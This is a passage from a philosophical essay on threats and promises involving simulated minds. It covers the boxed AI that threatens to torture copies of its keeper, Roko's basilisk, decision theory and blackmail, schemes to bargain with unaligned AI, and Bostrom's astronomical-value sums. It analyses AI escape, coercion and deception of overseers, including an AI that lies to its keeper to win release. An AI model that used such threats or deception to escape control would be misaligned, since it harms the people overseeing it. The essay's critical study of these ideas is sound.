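Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important. They recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI safety organizations, and people who think the subject is nonsense are less likely to belong to these groups or to answer the invitation. They also mention a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was also a 50% chance of an AI with subjective experience by 2050. That is some reassurance about the dates, although AI researchers are not especially qualified to say what consciousness requires.

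The survey doesn't measure how likely it is that you are in a simulation now, because Caviola and Saad asked people to leave out any minds created by someone simulating our universe. Its most relevant figure is the 90% for possibility in principle. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gave a lower probability, about 60%, that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. He lists making threats as one of the ways such simulations could be used that could lead to catastrophe.

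### What does doubt about consciousness do to the threats?

If simulations can't be conscious, you can't be one, because you are conscious. Seth makes this point against Bostrom's simulation argument, and the keeper of the boxed AI could make it too. An unconscious copy of the keeper would type out the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that it wasn't simulated. But this needn't worry the keeper, because the copy couldn't suffer.

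The keeper is unlikely to be certain that a simulated copy would be conscious, so let s be his credence that it would be. As before, q is his credence that the AI has made N copies of him. If the two are independent, his credence that there are N conscious copies is sq. On the self-sampling rule, his credence that he is one of them is sqN/(N + 1), which is less than sq however large N is. If q is 1 in 1,000 and s is 1 in 10, his credence that he is a copy should be less than 1 in 10,000.

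Doubt about whether simulations can be conscious helps him much less under the self-indication rule, which puts his credence that he is a copy at sqN/(sqN + 1). With a million copies, that credence falls only from 99.9% to about 99%. The rule also raises his credence that simulations can be conscious from 10% to about 99%. It seems implausible that a boxed AI could settle such a hard philosophical question by stating how many copies it had made.

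When N counts other victims, doubt about whether simulated minds are conscious reduces the expected stakes in proportion. When Bostrom's mugger threatened 10^30 minds with the loss of one happy day each, Pascal's expected loss came to 10^14 days. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that simulated victims would be conscious, the expected loss is still 10^13 days, or about 27 billion years. To justify keeping his wallet because of this doubt alone, Pascal would have to think there was less than one chance in 100 trillion that a simulated person could feel anything.

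Even a committed sceptic shouldn't be that confident. Seth himself writes that anyone who claims to know for sure what it would take to create artificial consciousness is overstepping. The mugger can also name a bigger number without making it less likely that computers can be conscious. So Seth's arguments can calm your fear of being a copy, at least on the self-sampling rule, but they give very little protection against someone who threatens enough strangers.

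### Is the same pain a million times over a million pains?

The boxed AI may run a million identical copies and put them all through exactly the same torture. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification. On Unification, a million identical tortures would involve no more suffering than one.

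Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so it would not be wrong for that reason. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of his tortured brain existed in another galaxy. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought quite likely on the evidence, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere by chance. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it exists already.

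Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in an infinite universe. Physicists have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If that figure is right, some observers will still get a reading of 3.1 by bad luck. We can trust our reading because far more observers see the true value than a false one. But if identical experiences count only once, seeing 2.7 and seeing 3.1 are equally common, and we learn nothing from the measurement.

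The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching parts of the two brains, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains at the start, you never seem to cross the table, but you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two lumps of brain matter were having two experiences throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

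Duplication has its own difficulties. If an infinite universe already contains infinitely many people in pain, torturing one more does not increase the total, even though there is one more victim. It is also hard to say exactly when one mind becomes two. Suppose a computer built from copper wire is running a conscious mind, and no current crosses an imaginary plane running lengthwise down the middle of each wire. If someone replaces each plane with a thin sheet of insulation, does the same for the computer's other parts, and pulls the two halves apart, there are two computers and therefore, according to Duplication, two streams of experience.

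The second stream must have begun when the insulation went in, even though no current was crossing there, because neither imagining the plane nor moving apart two halves that already worked independently could have created it. Bostrom accepts this because he thinks it matters what *would* have happened if something had blocked one half of a wire. Before the insulation was added, the current would have flowed around the block through the other half, but afterward it couldn't. If he is right, the boxed AI could double the number of its victims by splitting its own wires lengthwise with insulation.

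Bostrom then considers a computer whose parts are slightly unreliable. Each might give the right output 99% of the time, and on one lucky run they all do. It would be odd if the mind suddenly ceased to exist at some precise degree of unreliability. He suggests that such a computer could produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. A pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is suffering than when two are. The problem arises even for a single machine, so people who accept Unification also have to answer it. If Bostrom is right, Joe's experience could fade without his noticing, because there could be less and less of it while red looked as bright as ever.

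Duplication is the more plausible view, and Bostrom and Shulman still hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" experience as one. But a threat to vast numbers of people doesn't depend on Duplication. On Unification, an AI could still produce its million pains by making the tortures slightly different from one another. If it can vary a hundred yes-or-no details that its victims would notice, it can create 2^100 (about 10^30) different experiences. A simulated brain of a given size has only finitely many states, so Unification does set a limit. Most of the 3^^^^3 people in Yudkowsky's example would have to be exact repeats. But the number of possible human experiences is far too large for that limit to help anyone facing such a threat.

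### Does harm add up across people?

Multiplying N by u also assumes that harm to a million people is a million times as bad as the same harm to one. The simple case for this is that a toothache hurts you just as much when others have toothaches too, so each additional one seems to make things worse by the same amount. Some philosophers think total value instead levels off towards a bound. Others accept that numbers matter but think some harms are too small to count against larger ones.

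In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that an accident has trapped a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him at once, you would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks you should free him however many people are watching. If harms added up, the annoyance of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain.

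On a view called limited aggregation, harms to many people can together outweigh a harm to one person only if each of them is serious enough compared with his. A thousand lost legs might outweigh one death, but no number of interrupted football matches could. This view would give you a reason to refuse if someone demanded your life to spare 10^30 simulated people a mild headache. It gives you no reason to refuse Yudkowsky's mugger, who wants five dollars and threatens to kill people, because each of his victims would lose far more than you would, so their losses can all be added together.

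It might help to compare the risks people face instead of the harms they would suffer. If you give the mugger's story one chance in 10 quadrillion, each of his supposed victims faces at most that risk of death. Someone who valued her life at $10 million would pay at most a billionth of a dollar to avoid that risk. You could say that risks this small don't count against your five dollars, however many people face them.

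But suppose a chemical leak independently exposed each of 10^20 people to the same risk. About 10,000 of them would die, and it would be monstrous to let that happen to save five dollars. To treat the two cases differently, you would have to explain why it matters so much that the mugger's victims will either all die or all be safe.

Limited aggregation also leads to a puzzle about consistency. Many lost legs can be worse than one death, many more broken arms can be worse than those lost legs, and so on through slightly smaller harms down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death, which limited aggregation was supposed to rule out.

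### Does it matter whether the minds exist yet?

The force of a promise to create happy people also depends on whether creating them does any good. Many people think that we should make people happy but have no reason to create additional happy people, a distinction the philosopher Jan Narveson drew in the 1970s. Such views are called person-affecting because, on them, what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. If nobody creates a happy simulated person, no one misses out. So on these views, a superintelligence's offer to create 10^30 happy strangers in return for your obedience gives you no reason to obey.

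Most people who accept a person-affecting view treat threats to create miserable people differently from promises to create happy ones. If coming into existence could not make a person better or worse off, since he would not have existed otherwise, then creating someone only to torture him would do him no wrong, and almost nobody believes that. A common explanation for the difference is that the tortured person will exist and have a complaint, while a happy person who is never created will not. Critics ask why the tortured person's complaint should count if a happy person's gladness to be alive does not, and no answer has won general agreement.

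A superintelligence might try to avoid complaints by designing victims who are glad to exist despite their pain. Bostrom and Shulman consider this possibility and think we should try not to make minds that will probably have wretched lives, whether or not those minds would endorse having been made.

If new happiness counts for nothing and can't make up for new misery, a promise to create people can amount to a threat. Suppose the superintelligence would create 10^30 people and all but one in a million of them would be happy. The other 10^24 would be miserable, so on this view you should want it not to create any of them.

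The distinction doesn't matter when the people concerned already exist. Bostrom's mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself. Someone who says he is already running a simulation is threatening people who are alive now, if he is telling the truth.

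## Would a superintelligence carry out the threat or keep the promise?

A boxed AI that threatens to torture copies of its keeper may be lying about having made them, or it may have made them but not carry out the threat. Torture takes computing time, and once the keeper has firmly refused, an AI that wants to get out of its box has nothing to gain by it. How far the keeper believes the threat therefore depends partly on what he thinks the AI would do after it failed. The problem is worse for Roko's basilisk, because that AI doesn't exist yet, and by the time it does, the people it is supposedly threatening may be long dead.

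### Roko's argument

Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, where Roko posted his argument in July 2010. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, he was then an intern at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to build a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. One plan was for the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, and then to bring that about. Roko thought that even a machine with such admirable aims might have a reason to torture people. Spelled out, his reasoning was roughly this:

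1. Someone may eventually build a superintelligence of this kind, and it will control what happens afterwards.
2. The sooner it exists, the better. More than 150,000 people die every day, and until it arrives humanity might destroy itself.
3. Some people already know about that danger and could give more money to reduce it. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
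4. The AI will take this into account. It will see that being a punisher, and being predictable as one, would have brought in more money before it existed.
5. It will be able to punish those people, or simulations of them if they have died.

Roko concluded that the AI may have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the danger and gave less than 100% of their disposable income.

*Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, says the AI would hope to come into existence earlier and in more possible worlds, so that many people live better at the expense of a few victims. Suppose a policy of torturing 1,000 simulated donors had a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the AI forward by one day, and that each day gained would save 150,000 lives. The expected benefit would be 0.1 × 150,000 = 15,000 lives, or 15 for every victim. Roko admitted that such punishment would be unjust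 but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

The large number here is how many people the AI could save, so it affects the AI's motive but not the probability that you are a simulation. RationalWiki notes that Roko didn't argue that you might be one. That idea came into later versions of the basilisk from cases like Armstrong's boxed AI.

Roko added that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, since they could better predict what it would do. By his reasoning, reading his post could therefore put you in danger. Readers named the argument after the basilisk in a 1988 story by David Langford, an image that erases the mind of anyone who sees it.

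According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, although many retellings have him urging people to fund the AI out of fear. For donors who were already worried, he suggested buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate any winnings, and he answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing this. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of you will win, so by making that resolution you have arguably kept your side of the bargain.

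### The ban and the distressed readers

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of the subject. The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made the argument famous, and many outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed it. LessWrong maintains that they generally rejected it.

Yudkowsky later wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. He was angry because Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko himself thought would get people tortured for having it. Yudkowsky also feared that some variant of the idea might work. Since nobody stood to benefit from reading about it, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

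It is hard to know how many readers the post frightened. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, whom he didn't name, had been having terrible nightmares about the idea. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky claimed that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", but he gave no details. Slate later quoted a stronger claim from him, that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Blog posts such as *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* have repeated that claim. RationalWiki's editors report that worried readers emailed them for help. A few months after the post, Roko said he wished he had never come across these ideas, and he put the chance of the harm at about 1 in 500.

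A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 8.8% said yes, 11.8% said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 79.4% said no. People chose whether to take the survey, and a yes could mean anything from a moment's unease to months of nightmares. So the idea probably upset some people, but there is little evidence that it caused a panic.

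### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Suppose the AI now exists and you gave it nothing. Torturing a simulation of you won't change how much money the Singularity Institute received in 2010, and it uses resources that the AI could put toward its goals. Commenters raised this objection as soon as Roko posted his argument, and it is still the most important one.

A defender of the basilisk can reply that the AI should consider what *kind* of agent to be. A shopkeeper who prosecutes every thief may spend more on lawyers than he recovers in stolen goods, but he loses less if thieves know his reputation and stay away. Let G be what the AI gains if you comply and k the expected cost to it of punishing people like you who don't. Let Δ be the rise in the probability of your complying that results from the AI's being the kind of agent that punishes. Being that kind of agent pays only if

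Δ × G > k.

Suppose that G is 1,000 and k is 5. If Δ is 0.02, the AI gains 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 from being a punisher and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. If Δ is 0, it gains nothing and still loses 5. The AI breaks even when Δ is 0.005, which means one extra person complies out of every 200.

Δ is the difference between the compliance rate if the AI will punish and the rate if it won't, not the share of people the threat scares into complying. Suppose 1,000 people hear about the basilisk and 20 are frightened enough to donate. They are reacting to a forum post and can't see what the AI will be like, so the same 20 donate whether it turns out to be a punisher or merciful. Compliance is 2% in both cases, so Δ is zero, and a merciful AI gets the full benefit of their fear without having to torture anyone.

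Δ is above zero only if people are better than chance at predicting the AI's actual policy. Suppose you will comply if you judge that the AI is a punisher, and your judgement is right 51% of the time whichever kind it is. You then comply with probability 0.51 if it is a punisher and 0.49 if it isn't, so Δ is 0.02. That seems a modest requirement, and the larger G is, the smaller Δ can be. If your compliance were worth a trillion times the cost of punishing you, a Δ of just over one in a trillion would be enough.

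However, anything able to reconstruct your mind well enough to torture it could also examine how you reached your judgement. It would presumably find that you had never seen its design and were guessing. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) considered the similar question of whether a superintelligence would repay a human who had released it. He thought the superintelligence could conclude that the human's decision hadn't depended on its real intentions, with a chance of error below one in 10^24.

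Δ could also be negative. Roko responded to the threat by arguing against building the AI. If a reputation for torture made people 1 percentage point less likely to help, an AI with the figures above would lose 10 from the reduced help and 5 from carrying out the punishment.

You can also bring Δ to zero by adopting a policy of never yielding, which means doing whatever you would have done if nobody had threatened you, including giving to charity if you already wanted to. Your behaviour is then the same whether or not the AI is a punisher, so the AI gains nothing from you by being one. You can adopt this policy without knowing anything about the AI, but the AI has to be able to tell that you have it, or it may punish you by mistake.

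### What the decision theories say

Roko had a particular theory of rational choice in mind, and people have good reasons to take such theories seriously. Suppose you and an exact copy of you must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you each get $10, and if you both defect, you each get $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

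Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. Your choice doesn't affect your copy's, and you get more by defecting whatever the copy does, so you should defect. Your copy reasons the same way, and you both end up with $1. Yudkowsky proposed a theory that would let the two of you cooperate and collect $10 each. But a theory that lets agents cooperate without causal contact might also let them threaten each other without it.

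LessWrong explains Roko's idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is an AI that doesn't exist yet, but Alice has read his source code and knows exactly how he will behave. He will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she hates if she doesn't, so his future behaviour seems to force her to pay now.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't punish Alice, because she has already made her choice and nothing he does can affect it. Alice can see this in his code, so she can safely ignore him. But if Bob really is a punisher, following causal decision theory herself doesn't protect Alice. Paying will cause him to spare her, so she should pay if she minds the punishment more than losing the money.

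Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, given what it would indicate about the world. If Bob already knows that Alice didn't pay, punishing her can't be good news about what she did, so he shouldn't do it. If he hasn't checked yet, he might reason that he would be glad to learn that he punishes people who don't pay, since Alice has read his code and would then probably have paid. He might therefore commit, before he checks, to punishing her if she didn't pay. If Alice has read this in his code, she would pay for the same reason whether she follows evidential or causal decision theory.

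Functional decision theory, which grew out of Yudkowsky's proposal, treats your choice as the output of a procedure that other people may also be running or predicting. You choose the output that would have the best results across all those cases. Under updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, you choose a complete plan as if you had not yet learned anything about your situation, and then stick to it. Under either theory, Bob might punish Alice even after he knows she has refused, if being the sort of agent who would do so made it more likely that she would comply.

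But Alice can follow these theories too, and her best plan against someone who is predicting her may well be to refuse. If Bob correctly predicts that she will refuse, he gains nothing by threatening her. The theories don't settle which of them has to adapt to the other's plan. According to LessWrong, nobody has proved whether followers of these theories would resist blackmail or give in to it. Updateless decision theory isn't fully formalized.

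Yudkowsky replied in 2010, mostly arguing that you shouldn't think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out the threat. He also claimed that an obvious solution was for everyone to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail attempts, but he conceded that he couldn't yet prove this.

His 2014 reply was more careful. He began with the follow-through objection, but noted that most theories that let copies cooperate also cast doubt on it, so he relied more on another obstacle, that Alice needs to know a great deal about Bob. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. The AI would prefer you to believe in the punishment without spending resources on carrying it out, and you would have to be able to rule out that it was bluffing. Two AIs that badly wanted to cooperate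 might make the effort to understand each other that well, but he couldn't see why a human would do so for a blackmailer's benefit.

This answer to Roko is convincing even if causal decision theory is wrong, because none of the other theories gives the AI a reason to punish people whose behaviour never depended on its policy.

### What if refusing doesn't work?

A threatener might commit itself first. Imagine two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one of them visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels, they crash. Similarly, Bob could adopt a policy of punishing everyone who refuses, even those who have sworn never to give in. Alice could respond by swearing to ignore that policy too. In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before the other does, and both may end up worse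 off than if neither had tried.

Living first doesn't guarantee that Alice wins, because the order in which she and the blackmailer are born may not matter if each chooses by predicting the other. If she refuses and he punishes her anyway, her policy has left her much worse off, even if policies like hers discourage most blackmailers.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who would act foolishly when faced with someone who seems committed. He gives the example of two people who can share $10 if they agree on a split, but get nothing if they don't. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person's expected return is then slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so they would do better by agreeing to an even split. Yudkowsky's own expected return also falls, to about $3.33.

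The same method works in the model above, even if you occasionally give in. With G at 1,000 and k at 5, you could give in 4 times in 1,000 and being a punisher would still leave the AI worse off, because its expected gain would be only 0.004 × 1,000 = 4.

Roko's AI would also have trouble making its commitment visible. The driver wins because the other driver sees the steering wheel fly out of the window. If he threw it out on a dark road, he would just lose the ability to steer, and a commitment made inside a machine that nobody has built yet is at least as hard to see.

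More troublingly, an AI might punish people even when it gains nothing by doing so. People take revenge even when it does them great harm and it's too late to deter anyone, and an AI might have similar drives. Its builders might also design it to punish because they had heard of the basilisk and were afraid not to. Someone in the LessWrong discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that an AI might punish you because it suspects that it is in a simulation itself, and that whoever runs the simulation will punish it if it spares you.

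A policy of never yielding gives you no protection against an AI like this. If it will torture everyone who didn't help, you would be safer helping. So the follow-through problem doesn't bring p down to zero, but it does remove the reason for expecting an AI to punish people for not donating in particular. Roko's argument was meant to show that a well-intentioned AI would be driven to do this because it was good at reasoning about incentives. Without that argument, an AI that tortures people for not donating is just one of the many strange machines that someone might build, along with machines that torture people for donating.

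### Is it a threat or an offer?

The advice to accept trades and refuse threats assumes that you can tell them apart. Refusing a threat leaves you worse off than if it had never been made, while refusing an offer of a trade does not. To tell which one you face, you therefore need to know what would otherwise have happened to you. Suppose a superintelligence will revive only its helpers, in a simulated paradise. This is a reward for helping if it would otherwise have left everyone dead, but a threat to exclude people who don't help if it would otherwise have revived everyone.

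One test is to ask what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing you. Suppose an AI is already torturing a billion simulated people and says it will stop if you pay. If it started the torture to extort money, you should refuse, because people who pay are the reason such torture happens. But if it enjoys torturing people and would have done it anyway, it is offering to give up something it likes for something it likes better, and by the same reasoning you should consider paying. The victims suffer just as much in both cases, and the AI could make its offer in the same words.

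This test requires knowing why the AI acts as it does, so it doesn't help much when a stranger's motives are unclear. An extortionist also has an incentive to pretend that he harms people only because he enjoys it. The test works well for Roko's basilisk, because Roko gave the AI no motive for punishing anyone except to influence people.

### Would it keep a promise?

A superintelligence may likewise have no reason to keep a promise. By the time the one in *The Hour I First Believed* has to reward its helpers, they are dead and can do nothing more for it, so it is unclear why it would use computing power on rewarding them.

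The philosopher Derek Parfit described a human version of this problem, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. Your car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver is a stranger who will take you home if you pay him when you get there. You are a terrible liar, and you never do anything that you think will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying him will only cost you money, so you know now that you won't do it. He can see this in your face, so he leaves you there. You would have done much better if you had been someone who keeps promises.

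An AI that needs people to build it or release it is in the hitchhiker's position. The same model applies, but k now stands for what the AI gives up to provide the reward. Suppose you give up 10 to help, and your help is worth 1,000 to the AI. In return, the AI promises a reward that is worth 50 to you and that it gives up 5 to provide. If you can tell honest AIs from dishonest ones and help only the honest ones, Δ is 1. An honest AI then gains 995 and you gain 40, while a dishonest AI gains nothing.

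You have no reason to make yourself immune to an offer like that. If you had a policy of ignoring all promises, the AI would have no motive to keep them, and you would lose your 40. So you want your behaviour to depend on whether the AI will keep its promise, and an honest AI will want to help you find out. With a threat, trying to work out the AI's intentions only makes you a better target.

But someone who wants to read an AI's intentions may not be able to. Soares imagined a person who has a powerful AI in a box and hopes to be given half the universe for letting it out. The person inspects its code, doesn't fully understand it, and decides that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. The expected gain is a quarter of the universe, so the person lets it out. The person would also have released a dishonest AI that looked just as likely to keep its word. The AI therefore does better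 by being dishonest, because it gets the whole universe instead of half.

A contributor to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* reports meeting two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. They have the same problem as Soares's keeper. They would have done the same work even if the AI were never going to reward them, so it has no more reason to reward them than Roko's AI has to punish anyone.

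### Could humans make the offer instead?

Humans could also try to influence an AI in this way. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. People would resolve that if they ever build a superintelligence that serves them, they will use it to simulate hostile AIs at the moment of taking over, and punish or reward those AIs for how they treat the simulated humans. A hostile AI in the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, which would put it in Dr. Evil's position. Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

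Soares criticized several versions of this plan in 2022. He argued that an AI with a good decision theory would ignore threats, for the same reasons humans should. He also thought that humans with today's technology had no hope of running a convincing simulation, and that people often asked for more than they could offer in return. For example, if they ask for half the universe and promise the AI 1% of the universe out of that half, the AI gets 51% by accepting the deal and 100% by refusing, so it refuses.

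Matolcsi asks for much less and offers more. If humans build a friendly superintelligence and spread through space, they would use some of their resources to simulate civilizations on the verge of building AI. When an AI took over one of these simulations, they would watch what it did. To pass, it would have to leave the humans free to live on Earth for at least a billion years and rewrite its own code so that it would never harm them. It would have to make this change before it became clever enough to work out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that passed would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed would get at best a server to run on.

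Consider an AI that values every planet equally and has to decide whether to spare the Earth. Let s be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing the humans will gain it ten planets. If it isn't, sparing them will cost it one. It should spare them if

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s),

which is true whenever s is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it gains 4.5 planets in expectation. It can still take over the rest of the universe once it has made the Earth safe.

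Matolcsi denies that this is a threat, since an AI that fails can still retire safely on a server and would probably be glad that humans had created its simulated counterparts. That seems right for an AI that wants planets, but it is less clear for one that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that served humanity, but give it at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate at all. A 25% chance of survival is better than never having existed, but an AI that is already running and wants to continue may see the offer as more like a threat.

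Soares had answered a similar suggestion in the comments on his own post, objecting in part that humans might succeed in too few worlds to offer enough in exchange for help in the worlds where they fail. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure about an outcome that today's conditions have almost settled. If so, humans succeed in nearly all of the branches that split off from here or almost none, rather than in 20% of them. If success would require 75 lucky coin tosses, humans succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10^22. Soares calculated that even if the winners gave away all the matter they had, they would struggle to get the losers a single star in return. Matolcsi doesn't believe that humanity's chances are anywhere near that low. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off today rather than 200 years ago.

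Another objection was that the winners wouldn't know what to give the AI. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the winners can't tell which kind took over in the worlds where humans lost. Matolcsi answers that they don't need to know, because they give planets to whichever AI appears in the simulation, and it can do what it likes with them as long as it doesn't torture anyone.

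Soares also suspected that the winners would find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi accepts that the deal looks bad if you only want to maximize total value, because you give up several planets in one world to save one in another. But he thinks many people would make that trade so that their friends and their friends' children could live, and only a few of them need to be willing. He says he intends to do so himself, and he wrote the post partly so that a future AI could read it as evidence that some humans meant what they said.

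The AI would still need a reason to think that its simulators, if it has any, want it to be kind to humans, when they could just as easily reward it for something else. Soares saw no reason to think they would want kindness. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a civilization like ours would be especially likely to simulate this moment in history and would care what happened to the people in it.

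His plan has a great advantage over Roko's basilisk because it requires a superintelligence to predict humans, which is much easier than humans predicting a superintelligence. It could read what we have written and study how we keep our other promises. But by the time our descendants can keep this promise, they will already be safe, like a hitchhiker who has reached home. They may then have little reason to keep it, and if they wouldn't, the AI may be able to predict that.

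## How do numbers of possible future minds yield extreme conclusions?

Yudkowsky's mugger makes up his number, whereas people who study the long-term future calculate theirs from how long the Earth and the stars will last and how many minds they could support. The results are still enormous, and some philosophers have concluded from them that a tiny change in humanity's chance of survival matters more than a billion lives today. This argument doesn't require a threat. It also doesn't depend on whether you might be a copy, because N counts only other people, nearly all of whom don't exist yet.

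### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figures come from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently ruin its potential. He judges how bad such a catastrophe would be by estimating how much life it would prevent.

He starts with the Earth. If it stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

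Bostrom then supposes that people spread through all the space they could ever reach, and that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. His figures for the size and density of the reachable universe imply about 3 × 10^19 stars, and so 3 × 10^16 such planets. Each planet supports 10^18 years of human life, which makes the total about 3 × 10^34 years. He gives 10^34 as a lower bound.

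The largest estimate assumes that most future minds run on computers. The futurist Robert Bradbury calculated that very advanced computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. Bostrom assumes the human brain performs 10^17, so one star could run 10^25 minds at once. If stars last five billion years on average, each could support 5 × 10^34 years of experience, more than the previous estimate for the entire biological future. All the reachable stars together could support about 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

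Nobody knows how to build such computers, and the minds on them might not be conscious. Bostrom concedes that several of his inputs are debatable but points out that an error of a few factors of ten hardly matters to a number this size. A cruder estimate for a single star gives a similar result. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun puts out about 10^26 watts, enough to power 5 × 10^24 minds that each use as much power as a brain.

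The same computers could run miserable minds as easily as happy ones. If Bradbury was right, a superintelligence with the energy of one star could simulate 10^30 people through full lifetimes of torment, with energy to spare. Known physics may therefore allow someone to carry out a threat against 10^30 simulated people, although 3^^^^3 people would be far beyond what it allows.

Bostrom estimates how many people *could* live, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the expected number, weighting each possible future by its probability. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the estimate is 11 billion lives a century for a million years, a span based partly on how long other mammal species last. That makes about 10^14 lives, a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far. A civilization that used all the Sun's light could support about 2 × 10^19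 lives a century, or roughly 10^27 over 2.5 billion years. Newberry's overall expected total is 10^30.

Newberry calls the paper a working draft, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It describes a sceptic who gives settling the Solar System one chance in 10,000, rules out going any further and expects almost no digital people. It gives this sceptic's estimate as 10^28 expected lives, but the inputs give only about 10^23. The overall figure, by contrast, looks much too low. Newberry thinks it would be unduly sceptical to treat intergalactic travel as nearly impossible, and puts the number of biological lives in that scenario at about 10^45. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would add 10^36 to the expected total. The expected number of lives depends almost entirely on the largest future you take seriously and the probability you give it, and there is very little evidence about either.

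Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives much smaller numbers for the nearer future. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his range of uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He uses two methods, predicting how many AI companions, assistants and workers people will want, and projecting how many chips will be available to run them.

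Shiller's "digital minds" are AI systems that show enough of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Such a system might feel nothing, so you can't use his billions directly in a calculation of welfare. He also counts the minds that exist at one time, whereas Bostrom counts all the lives there could ever be. But expected totals have a similar problem even over 25 years. In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters, but the expected number depends mainly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of office workers or participants in simulations.

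### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom first multiplies the 10^16 lives possible on Earth by a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. That reduction is therefore worth 10^8, or a hundred million, lives.

He then turns to the 10^52 simulated lives and allows only a 1% chance that the figure is right. This time he considers a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20. The expected gain is

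0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

The published paper gives the figure as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20, so Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, which shows how little intuition helps in checking numbers like these.

He writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the people it saved. For anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, he proposes a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

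Bostrom considers maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends. His sums assume that value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it and whether or not that person exists yet. He also warns in a footnote that very small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning. That warning is important here because a chance of 10^-20 is about as small as any that people reason with.

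### What if every century is dangerous?

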